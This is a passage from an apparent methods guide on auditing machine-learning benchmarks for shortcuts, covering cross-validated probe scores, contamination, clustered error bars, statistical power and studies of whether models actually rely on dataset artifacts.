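Rerunning the training on one fixed split removes only part of this noise, as Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, explain. Some of the error in a score comes from the particular training run. The rest comes from which questions ended up in the test part, and every model trained on that split shares it. Only new splits reduce the shared part. If a designer averages the scores from K random splits, then:

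variance of the average = σ²/K + τ × (K − 1)/K

Here σ² is the variance of the score from a single split, and τ is the covariance between the scores from two splits. Adding splits never removes the τ term, because all the splits draw on the same questions. A common approximation sets τ to σ² times the share of questions in the test part. With a 20% test part, five splits would leave 36% of the original variance and 20 splits would leave 24%, so running more than five seems a poor use of computing time.

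Eve and colleagues found that adding splits kept helping for longer than this suggests. They ran experiments on simulated data, tissue images and language models fine-tuned on reviews, and measured the error that comes from having a finite test set. In their main experiments, 20 splits typically reduced this error as much as using a single test set 4 to 11 times as large. They advise readers to "split repeatedly". This is practical for the Stress-Test. A full five-fold run takes about 36 minutes for VSI-Bench and 14 for MMMU on one H200, a data-centre processor, so ten reshuffles of VSI-Bench take about six hours.

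Averaging can understate how well a shortcut works when some training runs fail outright. In Eve and colleagues' experiments, the language model XLM-RoBERTa usually beat BERT on individual splits but had a slightly lower average, because a few of its runs went very badly. Failed runs matter when comparing learning algorithms, but they are almost useless for auditing a benchmark, since the shortcut is still there for someone else to find. A designer should check the training error, then fix and repeat the failed runs. Picking the run with the best held-out score instead would be unfair, because it rewards luck. Any choice between runs has to be based only on the training folds.

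The choice of base model matters most for the scores of individual questions. Brown and colleagues ranked VSI-Bench's questions by how much training helped on each, once with Qwen2-7B and once with LLaMA-3-8B, using the same folds. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.58, and their top 1,000 questions overlapped by 59.7%, compared with about 20% for random lists. Random forests with different numbers and depths of trees agreed much more closely, sharing at least 93% of their top 1,000. But all of those forests received the same features, so their agreement doesn't make the forest's list more accurate. A question that two unrelated language models flag is a safer candidate for rewriting than one that only a single model flags.

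The source of the training questions can also matter. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) points out that an official training set may not resemble the test. MMLU's training data focuses on reading comprehension, while its test questions cover general knowledge. A probe trained on such data will miss many of the patterns in the test. Chandak and colleagues trained on a benchmark's training split whenever it had one, so if they used this data for MMLU, they may have underestimated its exposure to shortcuts.

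### A base model that has seen the test

A probe can also answer correctly because the questions were in its base model's training data. Suppose a model has memorised 10% of a four-option benchmark and guesses on the rest. Its zero-shot score is 32.5% instead of 25%. If the regularities it learns in the audit raise its accuracy to 35% on the questions it hasn't memorised, its final score is 41.5%. An uncontaminated model would have gone from 25% to 35%. Contamination has therefore raised the shortcut score by 6.5 points and lowered the gain by one point, so the benchmark looks easier to solve by shortcuts than it is, and the regularities look slightly weaker. The gain could instead be too large if training on some of the benchmark's questions helps the model recall others.

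Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025) found in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* that some evaluation images had leaked into training data in every dataset they analysed. A text-only probe can't use the images, but the questions and answers are often available online too.

The simplest check for contamination is to compare the model's release date with the benchmark's. Qwen2-7B came out in June 2024, half a year before VSI-Bench, so it can't have been trained on VSI-Bench's questions. MMMU was already public, so contamination may have contributed to Qwen2-7B's zero-shot score on it. Designers who run the audit before releasing their benchmark avoid most of the problem, unless they built their questions from older benchmarks or public web pages. In that case, they can compare a base model from before the source appeared with one from after.

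### Why the two versions differ

The revision of the Stress-Test paper reports lower figures than the first version and doesn't explain why. The first version names Qwen2.5-7B as its model and reports accuracy, while the revision uses Qwen2-7B and, on multiple-choice questions, averages the probability of the right option.

The scoring rule can account for much of the change on MMMU. The gain fell by 9.3 points between versions, and switching the revised experiment to top-1 accuracy recovers 6.1 of those points. The remaining 3.2 points are small enough to come from the change of model or ordinary variation between runs.

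On CV-Bench, the gain from training fell by 20.2 points. The zero-shot score rose from 40.1 to 47.3, while the score after training fell from 73.4 to 60.3. Counting unusable replies as wrong would restore 5.3 points of the gain. The change of model and the use of probabilities may explain some of the remaining drop, but the paper has no comparison to show how much.

The change in the VSI-Bench result is harder to explain. Nearly all of it is in the score after training, which fell from 56.4 to 42.7. The zero-shot score only fell from 25.0 to 24.7, so treating the untrained model's replies differently can't be the main cause. The first version also lists 3,056 questions for VSI-Bench and the revision lists 5,130, so the two experiments may not have covered the same questions.

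The forest uses no language model, so the switch to Qwen2-7B can't have affected it. Its score fell by 19.4 points on CV-Bench but by only half a point on VSI-Bench. A leaky feature in the first CV-Bench audit would fit this pattern. The revision explicitly excludes such a feature, but neither version says that the score of 75.5 depended on one. The first version said that all its statistics came from the training folds, but that would also be true of the leaky feature in the example of the book and the lamp.

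In the first version, the forest slightly outscored the fine-tuned language model on CV-Bench, 75.5 to 73.4. Brown and colleagues took this as a sign that carefully designed features can match a language model. That can happen, but when a simple probe beats a much stronger one, a designer should first check for leaked answers.

Both before and after the revision, training helped far more on the two template-based benchmarks, VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, than on MMMU and VideoMME, but the revision reversed the order within each pair. Differences of a few points between benchmarks are therefore weak grounds for deciding which one to repair.

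### Error bars for a cross-validated score

A score's uncertainty depends on what the score is meant to describe. If a designer only wants to know how exposed the released questions are to shortcuts, the relevant noise comes from training and from how the questions are assigned to folds. If the designer wants to make a claim about the process that produced the questions, the choice of questions adds noise too. Miller handles this second case by imagining that the questions are a random sample from a much larger population.

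For n independent questions scored right or wrong, with average score s, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n). VSI-Bench gives partial credit, so this formula slightly overestimates its standard error. For a score of 42.7% on 5,130 questions, the formula gives about 0.7 percentage points.

Questions about the same video aren't independent, however. For grouped questions, Miller recommends the clustered standard error:

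SE = (1/n) × √(sum over groups of [sum of (s_i − s̄) over the questions in the group]²)

where s_i is the score on one question and s̄ is the average. If questions in a group tend to be right or wrong together, their deviations add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, it rose from 0.44 points to 1.34. The same increase would take VSI-Bench's from 0.7 to about 2.1.

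For a gain over zero-shot, s_i should be the difference between the trained and untrained scores on the same question. Both models tend to do well on the same questions, so much of the variation cancels in the difference. If each score has a standard error of 0.7 points and their correlation is 0.5, the standard error of the gain is 0.7 points, compared with 1.0 if the designer ignores the pairing.

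These formulas become unreliable on small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using them with fewer than a few hundred questions, and finds that they also fail for grouped questions. VSI-Bench is large enough overall, but it has only 194 questions on route planning, so scores for individual question types need more care.

Cross-validation introduces a further dependence, because each question is used for training in some rounds and for testing in another. The errors on different questions become correlated, and even a tiny correlation matters when there are many questions. With 1,000 questions and a score near 50%, the usual standard error is 1.6 points. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.002, the true standard error is 2.7 points.

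Nobody can fully correct for this from a single run. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no estimate of the variance is unbiased for every distribution of data. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, simulated a case with 90 examples and 1,000 features. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and needed to be about 1.6 times as wide for that intended miss rate. The simulation was deliberately difficult, so the factor of 1.6 doesn't transfer to a benchmark with thousands of questions. They also propose a nested form of cross-validation that gives more accurate intervals but requires many more training runs.

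Bates and colleagues also show, for linear models, that cross-validation estimates the average performance of models trained on similar datasets better than it estimates the performance of one particular model. This suits a benchmark audit, because the designer will discard the trained copies of the probe. But in a five-fold audit each copy trains on only 80% of the questions, so the score is likely to be a little lower than if the probe had trained on all of them. Error bars also don't account for shortcuts that a better probe might find.

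### What to report

A designer who publishes a shortcut score should give readers enough to repeat the measurement and to see which choices affect it:

1. Name the base model and its release date, what the probe received in training and testing, and where the training questions came from.
2. Group the folds by scene, image or document. Give the number of groups alongside the number of questions, and the score with random folds for comparison.
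3. If the probe uses hand-made features, permute the held-out answers and confirm that the held-out features don't change.
4. Give the scores before and after training, by both probability and top-1 accuracy. State how many replies were unusable and how they counted, and include the control trained on random answers.
5. Repeat the whole procedure with at least five new assignments to folds, and report the range as well as the average. Check the training error of every run.
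6. Put a paired, clustered standard error on the gain, and describe it as a minimum, because cross-validation adds uncertainty that the formula leaves out.
7. Before acting on the scores of individual questions, repeat the audit with a second base model and report how far the two lists agree.

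## Shortcuts that the tests miss

A designer can follow all seven steps, get a score near chance, and still release a benchmark that is easy to solve by shortcuts, because a shortcut score is only a lower bound on cheatability. For example, Feng and colleagues described datasets that a model can solve perfectly without any reasoning, even though the usual partial-input baselines do no better than guessing.

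### Labels that no single sentence reveals

For the first dataset, Feng and colleagues made three copies of every SNLI pair of caption and hypothesis and labeled one entailment, one neutral and one contradiction. Then they replaced the caption in each copy with its label. For example, the hypothesis "Animals are outdoors" appears once with the caption "Entailment", once with "Neutral" and once with "Contradiction", and the caption is always the right answer.

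A probe given only the hypothesis gets the same input three times, each time with a different right answer. It is right on one copy and wrong on the other two, so no probe, however powerful, can exceed 33.3% accuracy. The copying also removes SNLI's original artifacts, since "nobody" now appears equally often with all three labels. The dataset looks much cleaner than the real SNLI on this test, even though a model given both parts can get the answer from the caption alone.

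A caption-only probe would expose the trick, so a careful designer would test each part separately. Those tests would not detect the trick in the second dataset, because Feng and colleagues represented each label by pairs of code words, with one word in the caption (A, C or E) and the other in the hypothesis (B, D or F).

| Word in the caption | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
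|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each caption word and each hypothesis word appears once with every label. For example, the hypothesis word B goes with entailment when the caption has A, with contradiction when it has C, and with neutral when it has E. If the nine pairs are equally common, each label still has a probability of 1/3 given only one of the words, so either word alone carries 0 bits of information about the label. The two words together determine the label, so the pair carries all 1.58 bits.

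Giving the probe both sentences doesn't help if the probe is too simple. Logistic regression on single words would learn nothing from the code words, because none of them favors any label by itself. It would need a feature for each pairing of a word from one sentence with a word from the other.

When the code words are placed in real SNLI sentences, a hypothesis-only probe can still use the old artifacts and should score its usual 70% or so. The designer would not learn from this score that a model given both sentences can reach 100%. Feng and colleagues also describe a version in which the nine pairs of code words are the entire dataset, and both single-sentence probes can do no better than chance.

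### One noun from the caption

Real benchmarks don't have code words added to them, so these constructions only prove that such shortcuts are possible. To look for them in real data, Feng and colleagues gave a BERT classifier the SNLI hypothesis and one extra word, the last noun of the caption. It scored 74.6%, compared with 70.1% from the hypothesis alone and 88.3% with the whole caption.

Researchers call a pair "hard" if a hypothesis-only probe gets it wrong, because it then seems to require the caption. Hard pairs made up 29.9% of this test. The noun added 4.5 points, a quarter of what the whole caption adds, so it let the model solve 15% of the hard pairs (4.5/29.9).

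In one of these pairs, the caption describes a boy hanging on a pole and smiling at the camera, and the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying". The hypothesis-only model answered "entailment", but it correctly answered "contradiction" when the word "camera" was added. Feng and colleagues looked up the training pairs that the model represented most similarly to each version. With "camera", the captions were about children and cameras, and two described a smiling child. Each was paired with a hypothesis about crying and labeled a contradiction. Without "camera", the captions described boys who were crying.

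Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the extra noun looks useless to a person. That is convincing for "camera" but less so for their other example, which pairs "train" with the hypothesis "A boy is playing with toys". The caption describes a toy train, and connecting trains with toys is a small part of the skill that SNLI tests, so some of the 4.5 points may come from legitimate comparison, though the experiment can't show how many.

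### Probes that see the whole question

A high probe score becomes more ambiguous as the probe is given more of the question. A model that scores well on SNLI without the caption can't have compared the two sentences, but a model given both may have used either a shortcut or the intended skill, and its score doesn't show which. To test for shortcuts that depend on the whole input, a designer has to block the intended skill by some means other than hiding part of the input.

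A test can miss shortcuts if its probe is too crude for the skill being measured. *Beyond Question-Based Biases* (Dancette, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) looked for shortcuts in VQA v2, a rebalanced version of the VQA dataset. An object detector listed the objects in each photograph, and an algorithm then searched the training set for combinations of objects and words in the question that often go with one answer. It found about 1.12 million rules, about 90% of which combined words with objects. Many rules overlap heavily, so the count exaggerates their variety.

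One rule answers "tennis" when the question contains "what" and "sport" and the photograph contains a racket. It was right for 98% of the 667 training examples and 99% of the 291 validation examples that it matched. It fails when someone asks what sport the field in the background is for, because the answer is soccer. Another rule answers "skateboarding" when the question contains "what", "sport" and "this" and the photograph contains a skateboard. It was right for 87% of 31 validation examples. A model trained on the questions alone mostly answered "baseball" to these questions, so a test without the images would have missed the pattern.

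Dancette and colleagues combined the rules into a classifier that scored 42.3%, compared with 44.1% for a network that saw only the questions and 67.8% for the best full model they tested. The rules ignore word order and the positions of objects, so the questions they answer correctly can be answered without either. But a person asked which sport a photograph shows would also look for a racket. Whether the rules count as shortcuts depends on whether the designer wanted to test recognizing objects or understanding how they relate.

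Another way is to show the probe all of the input, but only part of it at a time. HotpotQA gives a model ten paragraphs and a question that is meant to require two of them. *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a question about which country became independent when the Cold War started. The model is meant to find the year in one paragraph and use it to identify the country in another. It can skip the first step if only one paragraph mentions a country gaining independence at a particular time.

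The probe answers each question twice, each time with one of the two necessary paragraphs missing, and keeps the answer with the higher confidence score. It can't connect the two paragraphs because it never receives them together. The language model XLNet, trained this way, reached an F1 score (word overlap with the right answer) of 59.8 out of 100. With all ten paragraphs together, it scored 71.9. XLNet could therefore get most of that score without connecting the two paragraphs.

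Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that their probe is unfair to a model that has already learned one of the facts. A model that has learned when the Cold War started can make the intended connection from only one paragraph. This matters much more for today's language models than for XLNet, so a high score on the same probe would now be harder to interpret. A low score would rule out only this kind of shortcut, which Trivedi and colleagues describe as one form of bad reasoning among others.

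### How many questions an audit needs

A probe can also miss a shortcut because the benchmark is small. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect that exists, and researchers usually want at least 80%. Shortcut audits often have too little power, a problem that *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) found to be common in language processing experiments.

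GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science benchmark, has 198 questions with four options each, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). Suppose a designer trains a probe on the options alone. Guessing scores 25%, and the standard error at that score is:

√(0.25 × 0.75/198) = 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points

To rule out luck by the usual 5% standard, the probe has to beat chance by about two standard errors, or 6 percentage points. That means at least 62 right answers, compared with an average of 49 or 50 from guessing. The table shows how often a probe would reach 62, depending on its true accuracy.

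| True accuracy | Advantage over chance | Probability of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | none | 3% |
| 28% | 3 points | 17% |
| 31% | 6 points | 49% |
| 34% | 9 points | 81% |

Even a true advantage of 6 points would go undetected about half the time. For 80% power, the advantage must be about 9 points, which is the gain from a shortcut that reveals the answers to 12% of the questions. Detecting a 3-point advantage with the same power would require about 1,700 questions.

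Small audits can also overestimate the shortcuts they find. If the true advantage is 3 points, the audit will detect it only when chance raises the measured advantage to at least 6.3 points, more than twice its true size. Card and colleagues warn of this problem in comparisons between models, and it also arises when designers report a shortcut score only if it is significant.

Measuring a gain over zero-shot can take even more data, because both scores are noisy. In Miller's example comparing two models on 198 questions, the smallest difference detectable with 80% power is 13.2 points if each model answers every question once, and 7.5 points if each answers every question ten times. Miller assumes that question difficulty is spread evenly and that the models partly agree on which questions are hard, so these figures are only a rough guide for a probe.

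With only 198 questions, the probe also has few examples to learn from. In five-fold cross-validation, each copy trains on about 158. Suppose 1,000 different words each appear in three of those questions, always in just one option. By luck alone, about 16 of the words will be in the right option all three times (1,000/4³). In the training data, these look the same as words that really do signal the right answer, so the probe can't separate the two.

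The full GPQA has 448 questions, so a designer could add the 250 outside Diamond to the training data. The probe would then be more likely to find a pattern that the two sets share, but the standard error on Diamond would still be about 3 points.

### What a score near chance supports

If the options-only probe gets 50 of the 198 questions right, it scores 25.3%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 19.7% to 31.7%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* recommends Wilson intervals over the usual formula for small benchmarks. In its simulations with 100 questions, the usual formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Leaving aside the extra uncertainty from cross-validation, the designer can reasonably say that this probe, with this much training, would score below 32% on similar questions.

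That rules out a large advantage for this particular probe. A better probe might still do well, and the options might contain patterns that help only when combined with the question. Brown and colleagues give the same warning about their own method, since no text-only probe can detect an artifact that involves the image.

A designer can check whether the whole audit would detect a shortcut by planting one, for example by adding a stray full stop to the right option in 12% of the questions, and then training the probe as before. Card and colleagues estimate the power of a statistical test in a similar way, by simulating data with an effect of known size and counting how often the test detects it. If the probe usually misses the full stops, its failure on the original questions is very weak evidence that they have no shortcuts. This check would have quickly exposed DeBERTa's inability to learn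 from ten-option questions. Full stops are easy to find, so the designer should also plant a subtler shortcut, such as making certain words slightly more common in the right options.

Stronger probes make a null result more informative. Without images, Qwen2-7B scores about the same zero-shot on MMStar (24.2%) and VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (25.5%), but after training on the other folds it scores 29.5% on MMStar and 39.1% on VSI-Bench.

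Different models also use different shortcuts. Balepur and colleagues flag a question only if most of three language models show evidence of a shortcut on it, because the results from any single model are noisy. A majority vote makes sense for choosing which questions to repair, but it is too strict for deciding whether a benchmark is free of shortcuts, since one probe that reliably beats chance is enough to show a problem. Trying many probes, however, raises the risk of a false alarm. If ten independent probes each have a 3% chance of passing the 62-answer threshold by luck, the chance that at least one will is about 26%. The designer should therefore raise the threshold or confirm the successful probe on new questions.

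No set of probes can cover every possible shortcut. Feng and colleagues compare a partial-input baseline to a test of one hypothesis about how a model could cheat. They point out that anyone who could write down all the necessary tests would already have a rule-based system that solves the task. A designer can still test the most likely hypotheses by adding information in small steps and stopping just before the model has enough to use the intended skill. For a benchmark of spatial reasoning, the first probe could give the model only the text, and the next could add a list of the objects in the image without their positions. If the list raises the score well above the text-only score, the benchmark has a shortcut that a text-only test would have missed.

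## Whether a high shortcut score means that models cheat

A probe given only SNLI's hypotheses, without the captions, gets about 70% of the labels right, so the hypotheses must contain patterns that predict the labels. That doesn't prove that a model given both sentences relies on those patterns instead of comparing the sentences. On some benchmarks, whether using the pattern would be cheating is also debatable. A film review that contains the word "amazing" is usually positive, and human readers use that clue too.

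### Whether "amazing" is an artifact

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the very strict view that no single word should predict the label on a test of language understanding, because context such as negation or sarcasm can reverse what the word suggests. They call a task a *competency problem* if all labels are equally likely given any single feature of the input, such as the presence of a word. If a word predicts the label in a dataset for such a task, the dataset has an artifact.

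In their model of how artifacts arise, a writer thinks of equally many positive and negative reviews containing "amazing" but discards a share r of the negative ones. Positive reviews then make up 1/(2 − r) of those that remain, or 52.6% if the writer discards one negative review in ten. Collecting more reviews from the same writer doesn't bring the share back to 50%, but makes the deviation easier to detect.

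To find such deviations, Gardner and colleagues compute a z-statistic for each word and label:

z = (p̂ − p₀)/√(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is how often the word appears, p̂ is the share of those appearances that have the label, and p₀ is the share expected without an artifact, which is 1/3 for SNLI. In the SNLI sample described earlier, "Nobody" appears in 592 hypotheses and 93% of them are contradictions, so z is about 31. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words, so they set a strict significance level of 0.01/28,000, which requires a z of about 5. At that level, a word that appears 100 times counts as an artifact if about 57% of its appearances have the same label, while a word that appears 100,000 times counts as one if 34.1% do.

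The test therefore flags some ordinary words. "For" and "to" have the highest z for SNLI's neutral label, which fits the workers' habit of making a sentence neutral by adding a purpose. Gardner and colleagues also found signs that such words influence models. When they gave single words to a model trained on SNLI, it assigned each label a probability 8 to 15 points higher, on average, for the 50 words with the highest z for that label than for the 50 with the lowest. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural, so the model may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

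Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that this definition lumps together different kinds of correlation. Suppose reviewers tend to like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive label in "the pizza was amazing". Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. The label is *counterfactually invariant* to the topic, meaning that changing the topic alone never changes the label. The correlation with "pizza" would disappear among reviewers who dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine reviewers who use "amazing" as a criticism. Eisenstein wants designers to focus on features like "pizza", which predict the label even though changing them wouldn't change it.

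Eisenstein also shows that a competency problem would be unnatural. In a toy grammar for reviews, every word is uninformative only if half of the positive reviews use a negated complaint ("wasn't disappointing") and half of the negative ones use negated praise ("wasn't delicious"). Real reviews are very unlikely to be balanced in this way.

Invariance is also an incomplete answer. Negation is the standard example of an artifact in SNLI, but adding "not" to a sentence often changes its relation to the caption, so the label isn't invariant to negation. Eisenstein accepts that neither criterion singles out negation, and concludes that designers need knowledge of the task to decide which correlations are harmful. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) draws a similar distinction and argues that features the label really depends on are the more common kind in language tasks.

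Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing single words leaves some shortcuts in place, while balancing everything also removes what a model should learn. In their toy training set, the reviews "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise the four phrases and then misjudge "not very good". Balancing the two-word phrases too would mean showing each of them with both labels, which would leave nothing to learn.

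They also want models to learn some of these correlations. Someone who asks who the president is without giving a year usually means the current one, and a person who receives a gift is probably happy. These assumptions are sometimes wrong, but a reader without them would understand much less.

Part of this disagreement is about what a benchmark is for. Gardner and colleagues grant that the word "amazing" is useful for sorting reviews, but they object to relying on it when a score is supposed to show that a model understands how language expresses sentiment. A designer can avoid much of the argument by writing down, before running a probe, what information a competent person may use. SNLI is a fairly easy case because its labels describe a relation between two sentences, so one sentence should rarely be enough to determine the label.

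### Models that use the caption anyway

A model can learn the intended skill from a dataset full of artifacts. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) compares this to teaching a person with flawed examples. A person who sees the examples without the context has to rely on the flaws, but one who also sees the context may learn to do the task properly.

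They tested the idea on RoBERTa, which they had trained on complete SNLI pairs. They selected test pairs that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labeled correctly, then kept each hypothesis and rewrote the caption so that the right label changed. In one pair, the caption described a girl walking an ox in a green field, and the hypothesis said that she was riding her ox in a desert. In the new caption, the ox carries her through the Sahara, which changes the right label from contradiction to entailment. Any cue in the hypothesis remains but now points to the wrong label.

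RoBERTa labeled about 73% of the 300 edited pairs correctly, compared with 91% on the ordinary test. The word-counting model, which also received both sentences, got only 16%. Srikanth and Rudinger repeated the experiment on δ-NLI, where the task is to predict whether a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. RoBERTa scored about 76% on the edited examples and 82% on the ordinary ones. If it had ignored the context, it would have kept giving the old labels and scored very low on both edited sets.

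RoBERTa scored well below its average, at 42%, when the edit changed the right label from neutral to entailment. It scored 90% when the change was from contradiction to entailment. The overall drop of 18 points on SNLI is also hard to interpret. Srikanth and Rudinger chose pairs that were easy for simple models, so RoBERTa probably scored above 91% on them before the edits. Some of the drop may come from artifacts and some from unusual scenes, such as an ox in the Sahara. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high partial-input score is a warning that models might be ignoring the context, but can't prove that they are.

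*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) points out that writing the edits by hand limits the scale of such a study. It found that models trained on full inputs may still rely on these heuristics, depending on the task and data. RoBERTa's good result on SNLI therefore offers little reassurance about other benchmarks.

### Guessing the missing question

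A model that sees only the answer options may be able to work out what the question was. Balepur and colleagues (2024) tested this on ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag by having each model write a question to fit the options and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, models scored about as well this way as when they picked an answer directly from the options. As a control, the researchers replaced the invented question with an unrelated one from the same benchmark. Scores fell in 11 of 12 cases, so the invented questions carried useful information.

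They then read the questions that LLaMA-2 had invented for ARC. In a sample of 50 correct answers, 43 of the invented questions could be answered from the options, and 42% of those had the same meaning as the original. In a sample of 50 wrong answers, none of the invented questions had the same meaning as the original. But the two methods agreed only moderately on which items they got right, so guessing the question can't explain the whole score.

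Newer models appear to be much better at guessing the original question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* looked at cases where a model's written reasoning included such a guess. On ARC, the guess matched the original question 83% of the time when the model's answer was right and 9% when it was wrong. The figures for MMLU were 77% and 13%. Reasoning based on shallow cues was more common when the answer was wrong.

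There are two reasons to be careful with these figures. First, the written reasoning may not describe how the model chose its answer. It was at least consistent with the choice, since GPT-5 could predict the answer from the reasoning more than 90% of the time. Second, the model may remember the question instead of inferring it. Balepur and colleagues later found on the web 39% of the ARC items and 45% of the MMLU items they sampled. None of the model's guesses at the question matched the original exactly, but this would also happen if the model remembered only the gist.

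BenchMarker, a 2026 auditing toolkit from Balepur and colleagues, uses this distinction to decide what counts as a shortcut. Three language models answer each item from the options alone and then guess the question, and another model judges whether the guess matches. BenchMarker flags an item only if the models answer correctly but fail to guess the question. On TruthfulQA, the models solved 83% of the items from the options, but BenchMarker flags only 6%. It flags 12% of MMLU and 31% of HellaSwag.

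The 6% probably understates how many TruthfulQA items have exploitable cues. The models guess the question after choosing an answer, so a correct guess doesn't show that they used it to choose. A model could pick the odd one out and then infer the question. The experiments described earlier also found strong shortcuts in both multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA. BenchMarker's judge agreed with people on 82% of items, but those people also judged only whether the two questions matched.

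Balepur and colleagues then gave ten models the full questions. On 11 of the 12 benchmarks, the models were less accurate on flagged items than on unflagged ones, although some of the differences were tiny. If the models were exploiting shallow cues, one would expect them to do better on the flagged items.

| Benchmark | Accuracy on flagged items | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 60% | 78% |
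| HellaSwag | 74% | 79% |
| MMLU | 76% | 80% |
| SuperGPQA | 53% | 47% |
| All 12, pooled | 77% | 77% |

Removing the flagged items also left the ranking of the ten models unchanged. By contrast, removing every item that models can solve from the options alone lowers accuracy, as earlier work found and BenchMarker confirmed. So the effect on accuracy depends on whether a designer counts every options-only success as a shortcut or only the shallow ones.

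This is suggestive, but the two groups differ in more than their cues. The unflagged group includes items whose questions the models can guess, which are probably about familiar topics and may be easier for that reason. The flagged items would then look hard by comparison even if their cues help.

### A gain that hardly needed the video

Training a model on questions made the same way as a benchmark's can teach it the benchmark's shortcuts. When Brown and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B on extra VSI-Bench questions, the model's score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it.

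The two gains suggest that the model mostly learned which answers are common, but they alone don't prove it, because they could come from different questions. A model that had learned to count chairs would also get the questions with the answer "2" right, and its score with the video would be the same.

Some of the improvement does seem to require the video. On a reduced version of VSI-Bench that leaves out many of the most guessable questions, the same training raised the score by 17.4 points with the video and 11.7 without it. To find out whether the model follows the video or the common answer when it has both, researchers would have to show it rooms where the two disagree, such as a room with five chairs, and see whether it still answers "2".

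### Editing the cue

The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes two kinds of edit that can test what a model relies on. An *invariance test* changes something that shouldn't affect the label, such as the food in a restaurant review, and checks that the model's answer stays the same. A *sensitivity test* makes a small change that should reverse the label, and checks that the answer changes too. Srikanth and Rudinger's edited captions are a sensitivity test in which the cue remains and conflicts with the new label.

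A designer can also edit the options so that the suspected cue points to a wrong answer. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* gives the example of a question about which object best demonstrates an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only option that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model chose the glass bottle as the odd one out. The change in its answer strongly suggests that the model used this cue when it saw only the options, but it can't show whether the model would use it when also given the question.

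Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested judges on their full input. A judge here is a model that reads the log of an AI agent's failed run and names the step where things went wrong. In one set of 311 runs, the benchmark's makers had deliberately caused an error at one step. As a side effect of their method, the agent's written reasoning stops right after the faulty step in 310 of the runs. A rule that names the last step with any reasoning is therefore right 99.7% of the time, even though it ignores what the reasoning says.

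GPT-4.1, which had no training on this benchmark, found the faulty step in 58.8% of the runs. Xu and Gao also fine-tuned two small models on the benchmark's labels, and both scored at least 99.7% on runs outside their training data. They tested which judges depended on the cue by leaving the error in place and adding plausible reasoning to the later steps.

| Judge | Training on the labels | Points lost after the edit |
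|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | none | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | none | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | none | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, two runs | yes | 30.9 and 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, two runs | yes | 97.7 and 99.0 |

The comparison for Qwen3-8B is the most informative because the same model lost only 4.5 points before fine-tuning, so the added text explains little of the later loss. All of these judges had the cue available, but only the ones trained on the labels relied on it heavily. For a designer, a high shortcut score is probably a better guide to what models will learn from the benchmark's data than to what a general-purpose model already does.

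The experiment also shows how a cue edit can mislead. The fine-tuned judges followed the cue to the new last step in at most 8.4% of cases, and mostly chose some other step after the error. Counting only the answers that followed the cue would have missed the problem with these judges, which showed up as a drop in accuracy. The difference between trained and untrained judges was also much less clear when Xu and Gao filled the later steps with one generic sentence instead of plausible reasoning.

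*When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (Xin, 2026) reports a case where training did not appear to teach the shortcut. GooseReason-0.7M is a training set of 700,000 multiple-choice items. Each right option is a passage cut from a real document, and a language model wrote the wrong ones. A model could in principle learn to recognise human writing instead of solving the problems. But the artifact is faint. A classifier using five surface statistics, such as the share of rare words, ranked a random right option above a random wrong one 56.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

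Xin trained one copy of a small language model on the original items and another on a version in which a model had reworded all the options. Xin tested both copies on reworded items and on a variant of those items with an original wrong option put back. Restoring that option lowered accuracy by 2.1 points for the copy trained on the original items and by 2.7 points for the other. Because the copy that could have learned the artifact was no more affected, Xin concludes that it had not exploited the artifact.

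This is weak evidence that artifacts can be harmless. Training lasted only 60 steps, and on the reworded test the two copies scored 21% and 23%, where guessing gives 25%. They had barely learned to answer the questions, so their scores are little evidence of how they answer them. In addition, the original wrong option that Xin put back was written by a language model, so a copy that had learned to prefer human writing would have had no clear reason to choose it. A better test would have used a wrong option written by a person.

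### Shifted test sets

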